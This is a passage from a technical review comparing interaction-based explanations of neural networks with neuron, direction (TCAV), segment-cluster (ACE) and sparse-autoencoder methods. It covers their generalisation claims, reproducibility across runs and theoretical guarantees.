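Three studies from 2026 use the same tools on language models. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* examines supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of a task. In models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, most of the interactions that disappeared did so early, for example within the first 1,000 training steps. These were mainly high-order, and their positive and negative effects almost cancelled. Later training added many new interactions of the same kind while the gap between training and test loss grew. In most cases, more than half of the strength of the interactions that survived was generalisable. Here "generalisable" means that a language model of a different design has the same interaction, not that a network trained on held-out data does, so a useful pattern that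 only the fine-tuned model had learned would count as noise.

Fangbo Li and colleagues pruned two image classifiers step by step. Accuracy stayed at about 92% while they removed up to 14.6% of one network's parameters and 59.8% of the other's. By then, the networks had kept about 82% of their low-order interaction strength (orders one to three) but only 30% of the rest. With further pruning, the low-order share fell to about 10% and accuracy fell to chance. Across twelve networks, including four language models, pruning a module that the network needed removed about 35% of the generalisable strength, compared with 10% for a module it could do without. The researchers say the "direct cause" of the damage is the loss of low-order interactions that don't cancel out. This is partly arithmetic, because interactions add up to the network's output. While accuracy held steady, 96% of the removed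 strength cancelled out, so removing it could hardly change the output.

Qin and colleagues measured how much interactions change when a prompt's format changes. Their score is the average difference between an interaction's effects under the two formats, divided by the average size of those effects. It runs from 0 to 2, and any interaction whose effect changes sign scores 2. Fifty open models scored between 1.268 and 1.752, so interactions changed a great deal even in the most stable model. Scores were lower, meaning interactions were more stable, for larger models, models fine-tuned on instructions or dialogue, models that use all their parameters on every input, and prompts that included worked examples. Stability improved most in low-order interactions, which were already the most stable. The result for fine-tuned models seems to conflict with the claim that fine-tuning soon adds mostly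 noise, although stability under a new prompt format and agreement with another model are different properties.

### Is order a cause of poor generalisation?

The results so far show that high order and poor generalisation occur together. Testing whether one causes the other requires changing the orders a network learns. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) come closest to this in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, where they add terms to the training objective that encourage or suppress interactions of selected orders. Networks pushed towards low orders generalised better and resisted adversarial attacks better, but fitted their training data less well. Networks pushed towards high orders showed the opposite pattern, and those pushed towards medium orders fell in between.

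However, these are not orders of AND interactions. Deng and colleagues measure how two variables i and j interact when exactly m other variables are visible:

$$I^{(m)}(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{|L|=m}\big[v(L \cup \{i,j\}) - v(L \cup \{i\}) - v(L \cup \{j\}) + v(L)\big]$$

The average is over all sets L of m other variables, and they call m the order. By universal matching, the expression in brackets is the sum of all AND interactions that contain both i and j and no other variables from outside L. An AND interaction between i and j alone therefore counts at every order. In the "green hand" example, the index for the two words is 2.0 whether or not "he" is visible. A network pushed towards high orders in this sense need not have high-order AND interactions. The difference in definition also explains why Deng and colleagues find that networks are weakest at medium orders, while Zhou and colleagues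 count more salient AND interactions there than at other orders.

The experiment leaves another explanation open, because almost anything that stops a network from fitting its training data closely can narrow the gap between training and test performance. To isolate the role of order, one would compare these networks with others that fit the training data equally well but were trained with a standard method for reducing overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training.

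In a preliminary experiment, Fangbo Li and colleagues trained two networks together and penalised interactions that only one of them had. More of the interactions became generalisable, and the networks kept their performance under heavier pruning. The penalty encourages agreement between the networks on interactions of any order, so agreement may matter more than order.

An interaction's strength might predict generalisation as well as its order does. Li and Zhang found that the strongest interactions in one network are nearly always salient in another. An interaction barely above the threshold in one network can easily fall below it in the other, and so fail the two-network test. If high-order interactions tend to be weaker, they will fail more often for that reason alone. Comparing interactions of equal strength but different orders would show whether order also helps predict generalisation.

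Sensitivity to noise is another candidate for predicting generalisation. In Liu and colleagues' theory, order matters only because higher-order interactions are less stable, so measuring the instability directly should predict at least as well. They also argue that order explains an earlier finding by Xu and colleagues, that networks learn the smooth, low-frequency parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones. Their evidence is that low-order interactions are less sensitive to small changes in the input, but this fits equally well with frequency being the more basic measure.

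These studies compare interactions of different orders, but they don't test whether order predicts test performance better than strength, noise sensitivity or frequency does. All of them come from Zhang's group or from researchers who have published with its members. For a whole network, the simplest alternative is to measure the loss on held-out examples, which already reveals overfitting and takes one run per example instead of 1,024. Interactions are more useful for finding which patterns a network has overfitted on a particular input.

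## How do interactions compare with concepts found in neurons, directions and learned features?

An interaction can link an overfitted pattern to particular words or image patches, but it doesn't show where in the network the pattern arises or what a person would call it. Researchers who want to know these things usually start inside the network, looking for concepts in single neurons, directions in the space of a layer's activity, or features that a second network learns from that activity.

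Qihan Ren and colleagues object that studies of this kind usually rely on human-annotated concepts, "without formally defining or proving the concepts". They cite Network Dissection, which matches neurons to labelled image regions, and TCAV, which matches directions to sets of examples. Both methods have exact rules for when a neuron or direction matches a concept, so the complaint about definitions is too strong. The complaint about proof is fairer, because neither rule guarantees that the list of concepts is complete, that the network uses them, or that another training run would produce the same ones.

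### Neurons matched to labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested whether single units in image networks respond to things that people have words for. A convolutional unit applies one small filter at every position in an image, which gives a map of where the unit responds. The researchers compared these maps with Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit k, they:

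1. find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection;
2. enlarge the unit's map to the size of the image and keep the region M_k where its activation is above that level;
3. compare this region with the region L_c that carries the label c.

The comparison uses intersection over union, summed over the images:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

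A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts score above 0.04, the unit takes the label of the highest-scoring one.

The threshold looks lenient for small concepts but is strict for large ones. Suppose a collection has 200,000 pixels, a unit's strongest responses cover 1,000 of them, and lamps cover another 1,000. The unit counts as a lamp detector if the two areas overlap by 77 pixels, although chance would produce an overlap of only about five. If sky covered 30,000 pixels, the unit would fail as a sky detector even if its strongest responses all fell on sky, because its score would be only 1,000/30,000 = 0.033.

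Bau and colleagues asked raters to check automatic and human-written labels for units whose meaning people had already agreed on. In the highest layer examined, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones. In the lowest layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels. The method and a person sometimes described the same unit differently. For example, the method labeled one unit "crosswalk", while a person labeled it "horizontal lines". Both labels fit many of the same images, but only the second would lead a reader to expect the unit to respond to a photograph of window blinds.

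Their most informative experiment tests whether single units are the right place to look for concepts. They took a layer of 256 units in a network trained to recognise places and randomly rotated its activation space, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. Later layers can undo the rotation, so the network's outputs stay the same. Yet the number of distinct concepts detected by individual units fell by 80%. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concludes that units are much more interpretable than one would expect of an arbitrary set of axes.

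The rotation would not change any interactions, because the outputs stay the same. That makes sense if a concept is a pattern in the network's behaviour, but it is a serious omission if a concept is supposed to be part of the network's internal computation.

Network Dissection has the opposite gap, because it never measures a unit's effect on the output. A unit could respond perfectly to lamps without affecting the output. The method also can't find a concept that isn't labelled in Broden, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, so a unit without a label may still respond to something a person would recognise.

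### Directions defined by examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method in which the analyst supplies the concept. To test whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations of one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations. The concept activation vector v_C is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

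The analyst then checks how the zebra score would change if a zebra photograph's activations moved slightly in that direction. This is a directional derivative:

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here f(x) is the layer's activity for the input x, and h computes the score for "zebra" from that activity. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which the derivative is positive. A score of 0.9 means that moving the activity a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90% of the photographs.

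Random pictures also produce a vector, because a linear classifier will find some boundary between almost any two sets. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random counterexamples each time. They keep the concept only if the average score differs significantly from 0.5. In widely used image networks, red passed this test for fire engines, and stripes for zebras.

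The test guards against chance results from the choice of random pictures, but not against a bias in the concept's own examples, because those stay the same in every run. When the researchers used a "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked first, probably because chief executives often wear suits. A significant score for "CEO" might therefore be due to the clothing in the example pictures.

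The score also does not depend on the size of the derivative, so a concept that raises the zebra score by a negligible amount on every photograph gets the maximum score of 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against concept-based explanation tools, uses a version that averages the derivatives instead. That version still measures only the effect of small steps. Suppose adding stripes raises the zebra score only up to a certain point, and every zebra photograph is already past that point. The derivative is then zero and so is TCAV's score, even though removing the stripes would make the zebra score collapse. Interactions would reflect that drop, because masking removes a variable entirely.

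An analyst who suspects that a network relies on gender can collect examples and use TCAV to test that hypothesis across a whole class. Interactions would give the analyst a separate list of patches for each photograph, with nothing to indicate which patches convey gender. But TCAV tests only the concepts that someone thinks to propose.

### Clusters of image segments

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, tried to remove this dependence on the analyst's guesses. They say that precisely defining a concept is "not easy" and instead list three requirements: examples of a concept should mean something to people, they should resemble each other, and the concept's presence should be necessary for the right prediction.

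The ACE algorithm takes about 50 photographs of one class and divides each three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to full image size, runs it through an image network and groups segments with similar activations. After discarding segments far from their group's centre, it treats each group as a concept and calculates its TCAV score.

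People found ACE's groups coherent. Thirty participants picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time for ACE's concepts, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled. ACE finds the groups without labels, but people still have to name them, and they only partly agree on the names. When participants described a concept in one word, 56% of them on average used the most common word or a synonym.

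Ghorbani and colleagues tested the importance of concepts by adding and removing image segments. Adding the five most important concepts restored roughly 80% of the original accuracy, and removing them made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly. This is better evidence that the network uses a concept than a TCAV score is, because it measures what happens when the concept is absent.

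The researchers also scattered examples of a class's four top concepts at random over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages. It apparently relied on the parts of a zebra but not on their arrangement. For basketball, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, which appeared in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected.

ACE depends heavily on which image segments the network represents similarly. If the network represents two textures similarly, ACE puts them in one concept, even if people see two. Its use of three resolutions also limits the concepts it can find, much as the choice of input variables limits which interactions can be found. ACE would miss a concept such as symmetry, which belongs to no single segment.

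Later methods changed how the grouping works. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022), a review of the field, divides them into clustering and matrix factorisation. One successor to ACE masks the parts of each image that contributed little to the output, then clusters the remaining regions. Matrix factorisation represents activations as weighted sums of a small set of directions. Sparse autoencoders now use weighted sums on a much larger scale.

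### Features learned by a second network

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to copy the activations of one layer of a larger network. It has an encoder f, which turns the activation vector h into a long list of coefficients z, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each coefficient by a direction of its own and adds up the results. The table of directions, D, is called the dictionary, and each of its columns is a feature. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common form of the training objective:

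$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \| h - b - D f(h) \|^2 + \lambda\, \Omega(z) \,\big]$$

The first term is the copying error, with b as a constant offset. Ω(z) penalises codes that use many features, for example by adding up the coefficients, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the copying error. TopK SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients and set the others to zero.

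The objective rewards short descriptions, as does the search for a sparse AND-OR explanation, whether or not the network computes that way. It does not refer to human meaning or to the larger network's output. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and might invent one word for both. If the tree and pavement directions are perpendicular and always appear together with strength 1, separate features have coefficients that add up to 2, while a single merged feature needs only 1.41, so the penalty favours the merged feature. Inputs that contain only a tree push the dictionary back towards separate features.

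A related problem is absorption, in which a specialised feature takes over some of the cases a broader feature would otherwise cover. A feature for "animal" might not activate on the word "dog" because the feature for "dog" already encodes that information. An inactive feature therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing.

Training an SAE requires no labels and, according to *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), takes orders of magnitude less compute than training the original model. The paper also describes an "ambitious dream" of a complete list of a model's features, which would let people guarantee that the model is free of dangerous behaviour such as deception. Such a list would do for features what universal matching does for interactions, but no SAE has produced one.

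Learned features get their names afterwards, often from a language model that reads the texts on which a feature is active. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a description as a hypothesis that should predict how the feature responds to new examples, including ones that almost fit the description. They also report that, in several settings, SAEs trained on networks with random parameters got interpretability scores similar to those for trained networks. High scores alone are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned something. Counts of sparse interactions also need to be compared with counts from networks with random parameters.

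### Would another run find the same features?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random starting values. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their features between runs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a network's activity rather than a list of the features the network truly uses.

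Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared. Two features matched if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7, which means an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Directions 45 degrees apart are only loosely aligned, but they are much closer than random directions, which are nearly perpendicular in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The average probability of reappearing was about 0.75, and most features returned either in nearly every run or in almost none. The smaller dictionary and different model may partly explain the higher figure, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

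Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Descriptions of stable features more often involved phrases and grammatical roles. Unstable features tended to lie in the same low-dimensional region in every run, so the SAEs apparently divided that region along different axes each time.

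Two sparse autoencoders that learn the same dictionary can still describe the same activation with different features. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2. The activation (2, 1) is exactly twice the first direction plus the second, but it is also exactly the first plus √2 times the third, and both codes use two features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, every continuous encoder can be replaced by another encoder that is equally accurate but activates different features. A sparse AND-OR explanation can likewise be replaced by an equally accurate one that uses different interactions.

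Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if their copying error is low, features that are active together point in sufficiently distinct directions, and the data contain enough different combinations of features. They built SAE variants meant to meet these conditions and trained each several times on the language model Pythia-160M. The overlap in the table is the number of active features two runs share, divided by the number active in at least one of them (intersection over union).

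| SAE design | Copying error | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| The same, with co-active features kept distinct | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| The same, with a multi-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The multi-step encoder copied the activations best but gave the least reproducible features. On artificial data, the same design had an overlap of 0.997. The theorem guarantees agreement as the copying error approaches zero, but on real activations the error is still well above zero. Reproducibility made little difference in one practical test, where the researchers used the features to detect known concepts and all four designs were right about 91% of the time.

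In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the instability to the encoder, which in an ordinary SAE estimates all the coefficients in a single quick pass. They instead solve a separate optimisation problem for each input, during and after training. In artificial data with known directions, the similarity between a TopK SAE's dictionary and the true one fell from 0.98 to 0.18 as the number of true directions rose from about 3,000 to 12,000. Their method recovered nearly everything in all 16 artificial settings. On real vision and language models, it improved the consistency of dictionaries by 17.6% and of coefficients by 35.9% over the average of six SAE designs.

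In these artificial tests, methods that gave more consistent results across runs also tended to find the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries. This is a good reason to value reproducibility, but every run could still make the same mistake. For example, if trees and pavements always appear together in the data, every SAE may learn the merged feature.

### What can theory guarantee about features?

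Peng and colleagues assume that a network's activity is exactly a sum of feature directions, f(x) = Az(x), with at most K features active on any input. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough for the features to be recoverable, and that the inputs contain a rich variety of feature combinations. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary of features can describe the activity exactly with fewer features per input than the true one, and that any dictionary with fewer features in total needs at least 2K of them on some input.

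The uniqueness of AND interactions holds for any function, but Peng and colleagues' theorem requires the network to have a particular internal structure, so it may not apply to real networks. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't prove such features exist.

A second theorem makes their assumption testable. If it holds, small SAEs with the right level of sparsity should recover the most common features, and larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than 15%. These results support the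 theory, although a large share of the SAE features had no match.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a modified SAE training algorithm recovers all the true features if the data follow a stated statistical model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial data that shows how much recovery depends on that model. The method recovered 100% of the known features when its settings covered the frequencies at which features occurred, and 3.9% when they didn't.

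### What does editing a feature prove?

Researchers can change a feature's coefficient and see how the network responds, which gives SAEs a kind of evidence that Network Dissection's labels lack. The edit needs some care. An SAE's copy of the activations is imperfect, with an error e = h − (b + Dz). If an analyst replaces the activations with an edited copy, they also delete e, and may blame the feature for damage that the copying did. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change:

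$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here z′ is the edited code. If z′ equals z, the network's activity stays exactly as it was.

Even a clean edit along a direction can change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use. The survey describes a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, which a layer with two units, a and d, can illustrate. Unit a is 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, but later layers ignore it. Unit d is always 0, though the output would follow it if it changed. An analyst takes an input without the concept, where (a, d) = (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 with the component from an input with the concept, where (a, d) = (1, 0). The edit produces (0, 1) and raises the output from 0 to 1, so the direction seems to carry the concept, even though the network never uses this route in normal operation because d stays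 at 0.

Removing one feature at a time can also miss features that the network uses. If two features supply the same evidence, removing either one alone doesn't change the output. Interactions handle this case better because their formula compares removing each variable alone with removing both.

Learned features are not always the best way to control a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a benchmark in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to be steered to answer in a chosen language. A direction calculated from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same calculation with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features scored 42.3. The two methods worked on different layers, so the gap may not come entirely from the SAE. Still, the result is a reason to try the simpler method first when the only goal is to steer a model.

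Unlike neurons, directions and learned features, interactions don't give researchers something inside the network to change directly. Masking changes only the input or an early layer. Researchers have added training penalties that change many interactions at once, but these don't correct a single faulty pattern in a finished model. Zhang and colleagues hope to adjust a network pattern by pattern, which they call "communicative learning", but this remains a prospect because they don't edit an individual interaction.

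### Where each method has the advantage

| | Interactions | Network Dissection | TCAV | ACE | Sparse autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary of a concept | an exact set of input variables | the region where a unit responds most strongly | a direction, with no cut-off for presence | a cluster of image segments | a direction, present when its coefficient isn't zero |
| Account of the whole output | exact on every masked sample if the analyst keeps all effects | none | none | none, though removal tests measure accuracy | none; approximates one layer's activity |
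| Location in the network | none | one unit | a chosen layer | a chosen layer | a chosen layer |
| Human meaning | left to the reader | a label from Broden | the analyst's examples | people name the clusters | a person or language model writes a description |
| Labels needed | none for one input; matching parts for comparisons | 1,197 labelled concepts | examples of each concept | the class of each image | none |
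| Scope | one input | a whole image collection | one class | one class | any input to the network |
| Cost | 2^n runs per input | one run per labelled image | typically 500 classifiers per concept | up to 7,250 segments per class | long training, then little per input |
| Use for intervention | masks inputs; editing is untested | can switch a unit off | can shift activations along the direction | adds or removes segments | can raise or lower a feature |

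The second row gives the strongest argument for interactions. An SAE's features add up to a copy of one layer's activity rather than to the network's output, and later layers can combine them in complicated ways. Suppose the output is 1 when features A and B are both active and 0 otherwise. When both are active, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so their separate effects add up to 2, twice the actual output. The AND interaction formula would assign an effect of 1 to the pair and 0 to each feature alone.

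The variables in that formula don't have to be words or patches. An analyst could instead calculate interactions between a network's features, which would still sum exactly to the output and would also have a location inside the network. But Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs have 64 features active at a time, and calculating every interaction between them would take an infeasible 2^64 runs, so the analyst would again have to pick about ten.

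SAEs have a clear advantage for studying many inputs. After training, one pass gives the active features for any text, and the same features can be tracked across texts. Finding interactions takes another thousand or so runs for each new sentence, and those interactions have no fixed counterparts in other sentences.

This difference also affects how an analyst can test meaning. A feature described as "beginner" should activate on "novice" but not on "the statue has a green hand". The interaction {green, hand} is specific to the sentence in which it was measured. To show that it means "beginner", the analyst would have to measure it in other sentences, with new masked samples for each, and find a positive effect in those about beginners and little or no positive effect in those about statues. Two words are easier to interpret than an unlabelled direction, but they don't by themselves establish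 what their interaction represents in the network.

### Do interactions transfer where neurons don't?

Zhang and colleagues claim that interactions transfer between inputs and between models, whereas "individual neurons do not exhibit similar transferability". They suggest interactions may therefore be a more fundamental part of what networks learn. The article's main text and methods give transfer figures for interactions but none for neurons, so readers can't check the comparison.

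The claim about transfer between inputs is hard to reconcile with Network Dissection. The same unit can be examined on every input, and Bau and colleagues score each unit over an entire image collection. A unit they label a lamp detector has therefore responded to lamps in many photographs.

When comparing models, the claim is more plausible if it concerns neurons at the same position. Unit 13 in one network has no special relation to unit 13 in another, because training can put the same detector in any unit. Researchers therefore have to match units by what they respond to, as Network Dissection does with its labels. Interactions don't need this matching because they are named by their input variables. When two language models read the same sentence, {green, hand} refers to the same two words in both. Some of the apparent advantage of interactions therefore comes from how they are named.

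SAE features are a stronger competitor to interactions than single neurons are. Gerasimov and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Wang and colleagues identified corresponding SAE features in language models with different architectures. This contradicts any broad claim that concepts inside a network can't transfer, but it doesn't establish what share of features do. Peng and colleagues' range of 26% to 59% doesn't measure that share either, because it comes from comparing SAEs trained on different texts for the same model.

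The reported overlaps don't clearly favour interactions or SAE features. They include 21% and 61% for interactions, and 30% and about 75% for SAE features, but each was calculated with a different rule for what counts as a match. A fair test would give two models the same inputs, take equal numbers of interactions, neurons and SAE features from each, and match them by how they respond. It would then compare the overlap with what chance would produce, and measure how much of each model's output the shared items explain.

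Zhang and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in this claim. They concede that a network may contain various types of inference patterns, which their method projects onto the space of interactions. They add that the result is "not fully equivalent" to the function the network computes.

A projection can be accurate and still depend on the chosen vocabulary, as the parity example showed. When a network's interactions on an input are sparse, ANDs and ORs are a good vocabulary for describing its behaviour on that input, but they need not correspond to steps in its computation. Paulo and Belrose take much the same position on SAE features. Neither kind of concept is more fundamental merely because it gives a short description.
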